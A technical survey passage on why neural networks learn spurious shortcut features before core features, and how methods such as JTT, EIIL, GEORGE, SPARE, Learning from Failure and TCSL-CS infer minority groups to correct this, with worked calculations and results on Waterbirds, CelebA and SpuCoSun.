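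A high α therefore makes the detector's job easier. The shortcut needs less of an advantage to be learned first, the two groups' losses differ more, and the core feature catches up more slowly. Benchmarks with α near 0.95 are favourable cases for all three reasons.

The slowdown factor applies while the network has learned almost nothing of the core feature, and Qiu and colleagues calculate that the effect weakens later. In their experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature changed little as α increased to a threshold, then rose sharply. They suggest the threshold arises partly because the shortcut's gradient overtakes the core feature's at that point. Even at α = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core function perfectly, but it had an unlimited supply of new examples, including minority examples.

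*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers a class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some. Learning the frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly. The paper calls this effect gradient starvation.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extend the idea to features that differ in strength. They write zⱼ* for how strongly the trained network responds to feature j, and sᵢ for the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

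dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger leaves the network responding less to feature j. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are weakly linked through the training examples, in a linearized network trained with the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss when there are two classes). The stronger feature starves the weaker one.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that form two curved classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not change this. But when they added a penalty on large outputs, the network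 learned a curved boundary again. This supports the proposed mechanism, since the penalty prevents the network from becoming so confident in one feature that almost no gradient remains for the other.

Gradient starvation explains how a stronger feature keeps another from being learned, but it does not by itself explain why the shortcut is learned first. The definition concerns the trained network, and the theorem assumes that one feature is stronger.

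### When the output separates the groups

Yang and colleagues ask more directly whether the early output is enough to tell majority from minority examples. In their model, each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a shortcut vector vₛ and random noise, and vectors for different features are at right angles. The network has two layers and minimizes squared error. Their proof uses an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training.

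During this period, the core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to ‖v_c‖² · n_c/n, where n_c is the number of training examples in the class and n is the total number. The shortcut's contribution grows in proportion to ‖vₛ‖² · (m − m′)/n, where m and m′ are the numbers of examples containing the shortcut in that class and in the other class. With two classes of equal size, these fractions become ½ and (2α − 1)/2, so the shortcut's contribution grows faster if ‖vₛ‖²(2α − 1) > ‖v_c‖². This is Fazla and Hashemi's strength condition, with strength measured by squared length.

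When classes differ in size, as in Waterbirds, the condition for an error differs between them, which the single condition based on α doesn't capture. The land background appears with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so it pushes the output toward "landbird" with a factor of 3,442/4,795 ≈ 0.72. The water background appears with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, so it pushes toward "waterbird" with a factor of 0.18. The factors for the birds themselves are 0.77 for landbirds and 0.23 for waterbirds. Ignoring noise and a term that is the same for all images of a class, the network misclassifies a waterbird on land if the background is more than 0.23/0.72 ≈ 0.32 times as strong as the bird, and a landbird on water if the background is more than 0.77/0.18 ≈ 4.2 times as strong. This calculation is only an illustration, since real networks on Waterbirds are deep and usually pretrained, but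 it fits the error list of Liu and colleagues, in which waterbirds on land were more over-represented than landbirds on water.

According to the separability result of Yang and colleagues, early in training, with high probability, almost all majority examples get an output further toward their own label than almost all minority examples in the same class. The gap is proportional to ‖vₛ‖²(K − k)/n, where K is the size of the smallest majority group and k that of the largest minority group, and it has to exceed the effect of the noise. All examples in a class have the same core feature, so it affects the comparison only through its noise. The shortcut therefore does not strictly have to be learned first. A detector that looks for clusters of outputs within each class, as their method SPARE does, can in principle work when one that lists errors would find none.

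Once the near-linear model has finished fitting the data, which is still early in training, the important quantity becomes each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, R = σ/‖v‖, where σ is the size of the noise along that feature. With labels of +1 and −1, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · Rₛ/R_c to the output on a majority example, where Rₛ and R_c are the ratios for the shortcut and the core feature. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, this limit is 0.14, so the output depends almost entirely on the shortcut. If it is half the core feature's, the limit is 0.71, so the core feature could still contribute substantially.

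This bound makes sense because any weight on a noisy feature adds noise to the output, so a linear model that minimizes squared error favours the cleaner feature. The bound also requires the stronger assumption that the number of minority examples grows more slowly than the dataset, so that their share goes to zero and α approaches 1.

### A complete training run

The results so far cover the start of training or rely on a simplified network. LaBonte and Muthukumar were the first to analyze spurious features by following an ordinary two-layer network from random initialization to its final accuracy. Both layers train at once, with the logistic loss and a new batch of examples at every step.

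Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither entry carries any information about the label on its own, so the network has to learn to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability α and which the network can use directly. All other entries are random.

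Training goes through three phases. The first, Phase Ia, lasts only about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. Each neuron has an output weight, whose sign determines the class it supports, and an input weight on the shortcut. At random initialization, the signs of these two weights differ in about half of the neurons. By the end of Phase Ia, gradient descent has made them match in every neuron.

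In Phase Ib, which lasts about log log d/η steps, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. Their growth depends on α − ½, half the factor 2α − 1 in the strength condition. The core part of the weights also grows exponentially, and nothing suppresses it yet. But each step also gives the shortcut a constant push, which is about √d times larger than the corresponding push for the core feature. Because of this difference, the shortcut dominates, and by the end of the phase the network's prediction equals the shortcut on nearly all inputs.

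Phase II takes up most of the training run. As the network classifies majority examples more confidently, they contribute less to the gradient. The shortcut's growth slows, and the core feature's growth becomes exponentially small in the margin. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the network for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. At that point, accuracy approaches 1 on majority examples and 0 on minority examples as d increases.

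The proof for Phase II requires the minority share, 1 − α, to shrink faster than 1/log d. Minority examples push the shortcut's weights down, while majority examples push them up with a force that fades as the network becomes confident. By the end of the run, this upward force has fallen to about 1/log d, and the minority's push must be smaller than that for the shortcut to keep growing. For d = 1,000, 1/log d is 0.14, but any fixed minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, violates the requirement once d is large enough.

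This restriction matters less for a detector, because the analysis of Phase I holds for a constant minority share, and the network already relies on the shortcut by the end of that phase. In this model, the early-learning assumption is therefore a theorem for any fixed α above one half, if d is large enough. The more extreme correlation is needed only to prove that the shortcut remains dominant afterwards. LaBonte and Muthukumar also point out that a reference model should be trained at least until the end of Phase I, because before then its errors may not match the minority.

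### When the core feature overtakes

If the minority share stays constant, the shortcut's weights stop growing when the pushes from the two groups balance. The margin is then log(α/(1 − α)), the same value that Qiu and colleagues derive for a network that uses only the shortcut. For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a single idealized neuron, whose core weight starts at a small value w₀ and grows exponentially at the rate

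R = 2α(1 − α) · log(α/(1 − α)).

The core weight overtakes the shortcut weight at time

τ* = log(√(log(α/(1 − α)))/w₀) / R,

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

With w₀ = 0.001 and a minority share of 0.1, log(α/(1 − α)) is log 9 ≈ 2.20, R is 0.40 and τ* is about 18. With a minority share of 0.01, the values are log 99 ≈ 4.60, 0.091 and 84. At the learning rate of 0.05 that LaBonte and Muthukumar use in their main simulations, these times are about 370 and 1,690 steps, not counting the time the shortcut takes to reach its balance point. Cutting the minority share from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the crossing take about 4.6 times as long.

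Errors can be used to identify minority examples roughly between the end of Phase I and the crossing time. This window is wider when the correlation is stronger. In practice, it can also close because the network memorizes the minority examples, which cannot happen in the theory because every step uses new examples.

The formula is unreliable for weak correlations. R peaks at α ≈ 0.82 and decreases as α falls further, so the formula gives a later crossing at α = 0.6 (τ* ≈ 33) than at α = 0.9. This happens because the idealized neuron's output weight always equals its shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut also slows learning of the core feature. A real network has other neurons that can learn the core feature independently. In the simulations, a larger minority share made the core feature easier to learn, and several neurons learned it around step 500.

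### Separate parts of the network

In those simulations, neurons with large core weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. The network had divided into a core subnetwork and a shortcut subnetwork, and the core subnetwork was larger when the minority share was larger. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found the same division in networks trained on their parity and staircase data. Almost all neurons that had specialized in the shortcut stayed that way, while others gradually developed large weights on the core entries.

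Qiu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why neurons do not switch. Suppose a neuron's weight on each shortcut entry is larger than all its core weights combined. The core entries then have no influence on whether the neuron is active. If the rest of the network also responds equally strongly to all core inputs, the gradient on the neuron's core weights averages to zero. The network then has to learn the core feature with other neurons, and a small network may not have enough of them.

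The shortcut subnetwork usually survives after the network has learned the core feature. Let γ_c and γₛ be the contributions of the core and shortcut subnetworks to the margin, which is γ_c + γₛ on majority examples and γ_c − γₛ on minority examples. The value of γₛ that minimizes the average loss is log(α/(1 − α)) when γ_c is zero, and about half of that when γ_c is large. At α = 0.95, it falls from 2.9 to about 1.5, so majority examples keep a larger margin than minority examples even when the network classifies both correctly. In the parity experiments, the network kept its representation of the shortcut when α was high but gradually lost it when α was around 0.6.

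The division into subnetworks has been observed but not yet proved. Qiu and colleagues expect that proving the two parts stay separate would be difficult, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show it only in simulations. The strength condition and the slowdown factor both assume this division. The XOR analysis doesn't assume it, so it is stronger evidence that the shortcut can be learned first when the two features compete for the same neurons.

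### What the theorems assume

All of these results concern two-layer or linearized networks that start from random weights. A pretrained network may already represent the core feature, which would correspond roughly to a larger w₀ in the XOR formula. With a minority share of 0.1, every tenfold increase in w₀ makes the crossing happen about 5.8 units of time earlier, out of the 18 calculated above. The formula applies only when w₀ is small, but an earlier crossing agrees with the finding that pretrained networks relied little on the shortcut in the Domino images.

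The theorems also assume that the core feature and the shortcut occupy separate parts of the input, or at least separate directions in it. This is plausible for a bird and its background, but much less so for the negation words in MultiNLI, which belong to both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also note that their analysis covers one core feature and one shortcut, whereas real data may contain several of each.

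Most importantly, the researchers build the shortcut's advantage into the data. Qiu and colleagues give the shortcut a lower degree than the core feature, LaBonte and Muthukumar use a single entry as the shortcut and XOR as the core feature, and in the other models the researcher chooses the strengths or the noise. The proofs establish that a sufficiently simple or strong shortcut is learned first, but whether a real shortcut is simple or strong enough depends on the dataset. The kernel measurements of Lim, Kim and Moon on Waterbirds and CelebA come closest to testing this, and they show an advantage for the shortcut. But like most of the measures described earlier, they require the shortcut to be known already.

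## How do detectors turn early learning into guessed groups?

The theory predicts how a network's early output should differ between majority and minority examples. A detector needs a rule for turning that difference into guessed groups, which a correction method then uses. Most published methods guess the groups from a reference model, then train a second network in which the presumed minority examples count for more. The methods differ mainly in whether they measure the reference model's errors, outputs, losses or internal activations. Each choice requires a somewhat different form of the early-learning assumption.

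### Listing the errors of a partly trained network

The most direct method is Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues. Its inputs are the labelled training set, a number of epochs and an upweighting factor.

1. Train a network with ERM for the chosen number of epochs.
2. List every training example that the network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each listed example as many times as the upweighting factor says and includes every other example once.
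4. Train a new network on this set with ERM.

JTT needs the strict form of the early-learning assumption. When training stops, the network has to get minority examples wrong and majority examples right, because the list only shows which examples the network got wrong.

If the list were perfect, a single factor of about 19 would balance the backgrounds within both Waterbirds classes. Landbirds on water would need a factor of 3,498/184 ≈ 19.0 to have the same total weight as landbirds on land, and waterbirds on land would need 1,057/56 ≈ 18.9 to match waterbirds on water. The two values are nearly equal because α is close to 0.95 in each class, and 0.95/0.05 = 19.

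| Group | Original images | Perfect list, factor 19 | JTT's actual list, factor 100 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,496 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1,064 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 14,500 |
| Share of waterbirds among water backgrounds | 85% | 23% | 67% |
| Share of waterbirds among land backgrounds | 2% | 23% | 56% |

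With the perfect list, waterbirds make up 23% of the images with each background, so the background no longer helps to predict the label. The classes remain unequal, with about three landbirds for every waterbird.

The last column gives an estimate of what happened when Liu and colleagues ran JTT. After searching over settings, they chose a factor of 100 and 60 epochs for the first network. Their published rates imply an error list of about 257 images: 136 waterbirds on water, 69 landbirds on water, 49 waterbirds on land and 4 landbirds on land. As a guess at the 240 minority images, this list has a precision of about 0.46, a recall of about 0.49 and a Jaccard score of about 0.31. Even so, the link between background and label is much weaker in the resulting training set. The share of waterbirds also rises from 23% to 64%.

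This second effect seems to matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues upweighted only the true minority images, worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 86.7% for JTT. On CelebA, upweighting the true minority gave 57.2% and JTT gave 81.1%. They point out that a network does not always do worst on the minority groups, partly because one class may be rare. A more accurate list of minority images can therefore produce a worse classifier, so worst-group accuracy is weak evidence of how well a method detects the minority.

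The particular images on the list hardly matter. Replacing each listed image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The first network helps JTT mostly by producing a list with useful proportions of each group.

It matters that the list stays fixed. In a variant of JTT, Liu and colleagues updated the list during the second round of training, using the second network's current errors. Updating every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, but updating every 10 epochs gave 77.1%. Under the assumption that shortcuts are learned first, the likely explanation is that as the second network stops relying on the background, its errors no longer mark the minority. A related method, CVaR DRO, has no separate reference model and concentrates at every step on the examples with the highest current loss. It reached 75.9%. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's list, but their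 share of the examples that CVaR DRO selected varied between 1% and 10% during training.

### Splitting the data so that predictions change their meaning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from methods that need the training data in several parts, known as environments, between which the strength of a spurious correlation differs. Images from two hospitals could be two environments. Such methods look for a model whose output means the same thing in every environment. If Φ(x) is the model's output for input x, the condition for two environments e₁ and e₂ is

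E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every output h.

Among examples that get the same output, the average label should not depend on the environment. When no environments are given, EIIL searches for the split that violates this condition most.

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates the condition as strongly as possible.
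3. Train a new model with a method that requires groups, using the two environments as the groups.

A classifier that uses only the background shows why this can find the minority in Waterbirds. Its answer "waterbird" is always right on majority images and always wrong on minority images, so no other split could make the accuracy of that answer differ more between groups. Creager and colleagues prove that when features are two-valued and the reference model uses only the shortcut, the split into majority and minority violates the condition as much as any split can.

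EIIL measures the violation by multiplying the model's output by a number w, set to 1, and calculating how fast the loss in each environment would change with w. Suppose the background-only classifier gives its preferred class the score derived earlier, log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. A small increase in w then lowers the loss on a majority image at a rate of 2.94 × 0.05 ≈ 0.15 and raises it on a minority image at a rate of 2.94 × 0.95 ≈ 2.80. Over the whole dataset these changes cancel, since 0.95 × 0.15 and 0.05 × 2.80 are both about 0.14. If the two kinds of image are put in separate environments, the rate is −0.14 in the majority environment and 0.14 in the minority one. Moving any image to the other environment brings both rates closer to zero.

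In this example, EIIL's split is the same as JTT's error list. The two were also the same in practice on CivilComments. The search in step 2 was slow on its 269,038 training comments, so Creager and colleagues approximated it by dividing the comments into those the reference model got right and those it got wrong. Training on this split raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for training with true groups.

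EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the shortcut, but the model doesn't have to come from early in training. In the two-class Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so even a fully trained ERM model relies on it. On test images where colour usually indicates the wrong class, ERM was only 13.8% accurate, while EIIL reached 68.4%, close to the ceiling of 75%. The same invariant training reached slightly less, 65.5%, with the environments supplied in the dataset. In those environments, colour agrees with the label on 80% and 90% of the images, a much weaker contrast than between images where it always agrees and images where it never does.

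Creager and colleagues then reduced the number of wrong labels in Colored MNIST until the digit predicted the label better than colour did. ERM now learned the digit, and EIIL failed. On Waterbirds, they found that partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, and they suspect the reason is that networks rely mainly on easy features, such as background colour, early in training. EIIL therefore depends on early learning for some datasets but not others.

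### Clustering instead of counting errors

A network can treat two groups differently without misclassifying either of them during training. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) therefore look for groups in the network's internal activations rather than in its training errors. They argue that a network's answer is a fixed function of the activations in its last hidden layer, so if two groups in the same class had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. If its accuracy on the two groups differs, their activations must be separable to some degree, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the more separable they are.

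Their method, GEORGE, takes only the training data and class labels.

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples within each class.
4. Train a new network with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the worst group's loss, treating each cluster as a group.

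GEORGE chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are the most likely to be minority groups, so Sohoni and colleagues first divide the data into too many clusters and then discard the spurious ones.

This is the weakest form of the assumption among these methods. The network has to represent the shortcut, but it doesn't have to learn it first or make errors because of it. However, a clustering algorithm may not find the right boundary even when the groups are partly separable. On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster that contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but the guaranteed precision for that cluster was only 0.19. For blond men in CelebA, the corresponding recall was 0.88 and the precision 0.14, so up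 to six of every seven people in the cluster were women.

On CelebA, this low precision hurt GEORGE, which raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.3% to 53.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. Sohoni and colleagues then replaced the activations with those of BiT, a pretrained image network that they did not train on CelebA. Precision for blond men rose to 0.93 and recall fell to 0.68, but worst-group accuracy still rose to 87.3%. Recall therefore does not always matter more than precision, because when a method minimizes the loss of a whole cluster, the majority examples in it can hide how badly the network does on the minority. On the other datasets, however, BiT gave worse results than the ERM activations.

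GEORGE also found groups in a collection of skin photographs. About half the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to tell from malignant ones. GEORGE separated the images with patches from those without. In 70% of runs, it also split off a cluster in which at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in each of the other clusters. Sohoni and colleagues had not defined this group in advance. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 for this group. Retraining on the clusters left the group's AUC almost unchanged at 0.876, so GEORGE helped to identify the weakness here but not to correct it.

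SPARE, from Yang and colleagues, clusters the network's outputs early in training instead of its activations at the end.

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output, again using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.
3. Continue training on batches in which an example's chance of selection is proportional to (1/size of its cluster)^r, where the clusters' silhouette scores determine the exponent r.

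SPARE relies on the separability result described earlier, which does not require the network to misclassify minority examples. With perfect clusters and r = 1, each of the four Waterbirds groups would fill a quarter of an average batch. Any given image of a waterbird on land would be 3,498/56 ≈ 62 times as likely to be drawn as any given image of a landbird on land. This balances the classes as well as the backgrounds, whereas upweighting a perfect error list by 19 would balance only the backgrounds.

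To separate the effect of SPARE's guessed groups from that of its sampling, Yang and colleagues combined the guessed groups with other training methods on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 86.2% with JTT's upweighting, 87.6% with group DRO and 91.6% with SPARE's own sampling. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.9%, so using the guessed groups lowered its accuracy by only 2.3 points. Replacing group DRO with SPARE's sampling, on the same guessed groups, raised accuracy by about four points.

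Methods differ more when a dataset has two shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars, both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. When JTT took its error list after one epoch, the resulting classifier lost 8.1 points of accuracy when the background was misleading and 13.3 when the object was. With a list from the second epoch, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. Correcting for one shortcut had increased reliance on the other, and EIIL showed the same pattern. SPARE's losses were 5.3 and 3.1 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to minority lists that are too small, because small lists need heavy upweighting, which amplifies any weaker correlation within them.

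Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes from ImageNet and no labelled shortcuts. They looked at the clusters from a few early epochs and noticed that one cluster of insects mostly showed green leaves. To check the result, they labelled the backgrounds of insects and frogs by hand. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE, 82.6% for JTT and 78.8% for EIIL. Accuracy on minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. Precision figures would make the comparison more informative. Still, this test matches the conditions detectors are designed for, and SPARE helped its users find a shortcut they had not known about.

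### Making the reference model more biased

JTT depends on stopping the first network before it learns too much. Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, instead uses a reference network that should stay biased throughout training. It trains this network and the final classifier at the same time, in small batches.

1. Update the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already classifies well.
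2. Compare the two networks' losses on each example in the batch.
3. Update the final classifier with the ordinary loss, giving more weight to examples on which the biased network does comparatively badly.

The loss in step 1 is generalized cross-entropy,

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. If the network learns the shortcut first, majority examples soon have a high p and minority examples a low one, so the minority loses most of its power to correct the network.

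The weight in step 3, which Nam and colleagues call relative difficulty, is

W = L_B/(L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased network and the final classifier. Suppose the biased network uses only the background and has losses of 0.05 on majority images and 3.0 on minority images, as calculated earlier for α = 0.95. If the final classifier has a loss of 0.5 on both, a majority image gets a weight of 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 and a minority image one of 3.0/3.5 ≈ 0.86. Learning from Failure never has to decide which examples belong to the minority, because its output is a weight that changes during training, not a list.

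The method needs the network to learn the shortcut first, and then tries to keep it relying on that shortcut. The second step proved essential. On the ten-class Colored MNIST with α = 0.99, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on test images without the correlation to 74.0%, from 50.3% with ordinary training. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%. An ordinary network eventually classified about half of the minority images correctly, so it had partly learned the digits, while the deliberately biased network did little better than guess on them.

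Generalized cross-entropy strengthens reliance on whichever feature the network learns first, so it would strengthen reliance on the core feature if the network learned that before the shortcut.

Nam and colleagues also built a more realistic test from photographs of six actions. In training, each action appears in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, while the test photographs show the actions elsewhere. Their method raised average accuracy from 51.9% with ordinary training to 63.0%. It improved accuracy on all six actions, though by different amounts.

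TCSL-CS, a 2026 method by Fazla and Hashemi, still builds on the same assumption. It also trains a deliberately biased network, but uses the network to select a small training set, called a coreset, on which ordinary training should work well. The inputs to TCSL-CS are the training data, the class labels and the fraction of the data to keep.

1. Train a biased network. After each epoch, give every example a new weight, exp(−loss/median loss), so that the examples with the lowest loss count most.
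2. Freeze the biased network and train a second network on the same data. Before calculating the loss, add the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the second network's scores.
3. Average each example's loss over the epochs, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how difficult the shortcut is in that example, and the second how difficult the core feature is.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters by their losses in the biased network, and treat the cluster with high losses as the minority.
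5. Fill the coreset with the presumed minority first, then with examples from the other cluster, chosen by the difficulty of their core feature.

The weights in step 1 can almost remove the minority from training. For the earlier background-only losses, the median is 0.05 because most examples are in the majority. A majority image therefore gets a weight of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, while a minority image, with a loss about 58 times the median, gets a weight of practically zero.

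In step 2, the biased network favours the correct class by 2.94 on majority images, so their loss is small before the second network contributes anything. On minority images, it favours the wrong class by 2.94, which the second network has to overcome. Learning the background again would therefore do little to reduce the second network's loss.

For small coresets, step 5 takes majority examples from the whole range of difficulty to keep the set varied. For larger ones, it favors examples whose core feature is easy, because Fazla and Hashemi argue that a simple shortcut combined with a difficult core feature contributes most to the bias.

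Keeping 10% of Waterbirds leaves a coreset of 479 images. If the detector identified the minority perfectly, the coreset would contain all 240 minority images and 239 majority images. This would cut the majority by a factor of 19, which has the same effect on the proportions as upweighting the minority by 19.

Training on the actual coreset gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the same kind of training on the full dataset. Fazla and Hashemi also used the true groups to select 10% of the images, taking every minority image and a random sample of the majority. Training on these images gave 92.7%, so perfect detection would have added less than one point.

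A much simpler selection rule also does well on Waterbirds. Training on the 10% of images with the largest prediction errors early in an ordinary run gave 88.1%, without a deliberately biased network or a second network. But the same rule gave only 52.7% on Colored MNIST with α = 0.995, where TCSL-CS reached 83.4%. On MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds, the simpler rule gave 35.2% and TCSL-CS gave 79.4%. Waterbirds is therefore too easy to show whether the additional steps are worthwhile.

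Fazla and Hashemi used Waterbirds for a different check because its birds and backgrounds can be separated. They trained one network on the birds alone and compared its average losses with the core-difficulty scores from the full images. For the 100 images with the highest scores, the cosine similarity was 0.918, where 1 would mean the two sets of values were proportional. This supports the claim that the second network's losses mainly reflect the bird.

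### Reported accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy in percent, beside the figures the same paper lists for ERM and for group DRO, which trains with the true groups. TCSL-CS has no CelebA result.

| Dataset | Method | ERM | Method's result | True groups | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 72.6 | 78.0 | 91.4 | Liu and colleagues |
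| Waterbirds | JTT | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | EIIL | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 | Creager and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | GEORGE | 62.6 | 76.2 | 89.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | SPARE | 62.6 | 91.6 | 89.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | TCSL-CS | 81.2 (classes balanced) | 91.9 | 91.4 | Fazla and Hashemi |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 47.2 | 77.2 | 88.9 | Liu and colleagues |
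| CelebA | JTT | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| CelebA | EIIL | 47.7 | 81.7 | 88.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| CelebA | GEORGE | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 | Sohoni and colleagues |
| CelebA | SPARE | 47.7 | 90.3 | 88.9 | Yang and colleagues |

Every method improves on ERM, but figures from different papers are not directly comparable because the researchers tuned their networks differently. Some used validation images with group labels to choose settings, while Sohoni and colleagues did not. Such choices can greatly affect even the baselines. ERM with balanced classes reached 62.8% on Waterbirds in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's, an 18-point difference that is as large as EIIL's improvement over its own baseline.

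Results for the same method also vary between papers. EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.7% in its original paper, 83.5% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues and 77.2% in the one by Fazla and Hashemi. JTT's figures, in the same order, are 86.7%, 83.1% and 86.0%. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another when their results come from different papers.

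SPARE's results are slightly higher than those of group DRO with the true groups on both datasets. But the two methods also train the final classifier differently, so the higher results don't show that SPARE's guessed groups are better than the true ones. When Yang and colleagues trained with group DRO on Waterbirds using either the guessed or the true groups, the true groups gave the higher accuracy.

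## What happens when the shortcut is only slightly easier, or its signal is weak?

Detectors work best when the early network relies almost entirely on the shortcut. In an invented example where it also relies on the core feature, an early Waterbirds model misclassifies 120 of the 240 minority images and 300 of the 4,555 majority images. Its error list contains 420 images, with a precision of 120/420 ≈ 29%, a recall of 120/240 = 50% and a Jaccard score of 120/(420 + 240 − 120) ≈ 0.22.

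This list is much better than chance, since 420 images picked at random would include only about 21 from the minority. But upweighting its images does little to weaken the correlation. A factor of 19, which would balance the backgrounds if the list were perfect, lowers α only from 0.95 to 0.81. No factor could bring α below 0.71, because 71% of the extra weight goes to majority images. At a factor of 19, the 120 minority images missing from the list also fall from 2.5% to 1.0% of the total weight.

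A model that gave the bird and the background equal weight would make errors at roughly these rates. On minority images the two cues would cancel out, leaving the answer to chance, and on majority images they would reinforce each other. Such a model may well have learned the background first, but a model's errors identify the minority images only if it relies on the background much more than on the bird.

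### A shortcut that takes longer to learn

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, built a dataset called SpuCoSun to test how the speed at which a network learns the shortcut affects detectors. The task is to sort photographs of places into four classes: recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure. They pasted a computer-generated object, up to a quarter of the picture in size, into the centre of each photograph. In the training set, 98.5% of the photographs in each class contain the same kind of object: sports equipment for recreational places, fruit or vegetables for residential places, baked goods for cultural places, and containers such as barrels for infrastructure. Each of the other three kinds appears in 0.5% of the class. The four classes and four kinds of object make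 16 groups, and α is 0.985. The scene is the core feature and the object in front of it is the shortcut, which is the reverse of Waterbirds.

SpuCoSun has two versions, which differ only in how varied the objects are. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, but can be a golf ball, a tennis ball or a basketball in the slow version. The other three kinds of object differ in the same way. A network takes longer to learn that three different-looking objects all go with the same class, and Joshi and colleagues confirmed this by comparing accuracy on majority and minority images during training.

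In both versions, the network still learns the object before the scene, so the early-learning assumption holds for the order of learning. Only how much earlier the network learns the shortcut changes.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, after tuning on held-out images with group labels. Balancing with the true groups means drawing equal numbers of training images from all 16 groups. Because the groups aren't guessed, the result roughly indicates the accuracy possible with a perfect detector.

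| Method | Slow shortcut | Compared with balancing | Fast shortcut | Compared with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.3 | −40.6 | 21.9 | −42.5 |
| JTT | 55.8 | −14.1 | 63.5 | −0.9 |
| SPARE | 62.2 | −7.7 | 66.3 | +1.9 |
| EIIL | 65.9 | −4.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Balancing with true groups | 69.9 | | 64.4 | |

The fast shortcut harms ordinary training more than the slow one does, and it is also harder to correct when the groups are known. It therefore makes sense to compare each detector with balancing in the same version. With the fast shortcut, all three detectors do about as well as balancing. With the slow one, JTT trails balancing by 14.1 points and SPARE by 7.7, so these two detectors correct less of the harm.

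Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the network's early use of the scene. When the object, which is the shortcut, takes longer to learn, the network partly relies on the scene from the start and so classifies some minority images correctly. A detector then misclassifies them as majority images. Joshi and colleagues checked the inferred groups directly and found that the detectors put a larger fraction of minority examples in the majority group when the shortcut was slower to learn.

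The case against EIIL is less clear. Joshi and colleagues describe it as falling far behind methods that use the true groups. But EIIL uses group DRO for its second round of training, and group DRO with the true groups reached only 65.5% on the slow version, so EIIL's inferred groups worked as well as the true ones. Its four-point deficit may come from group DRO itself, which scored 4.4 points lower than simple balancing on this dataset when both used the true groups.

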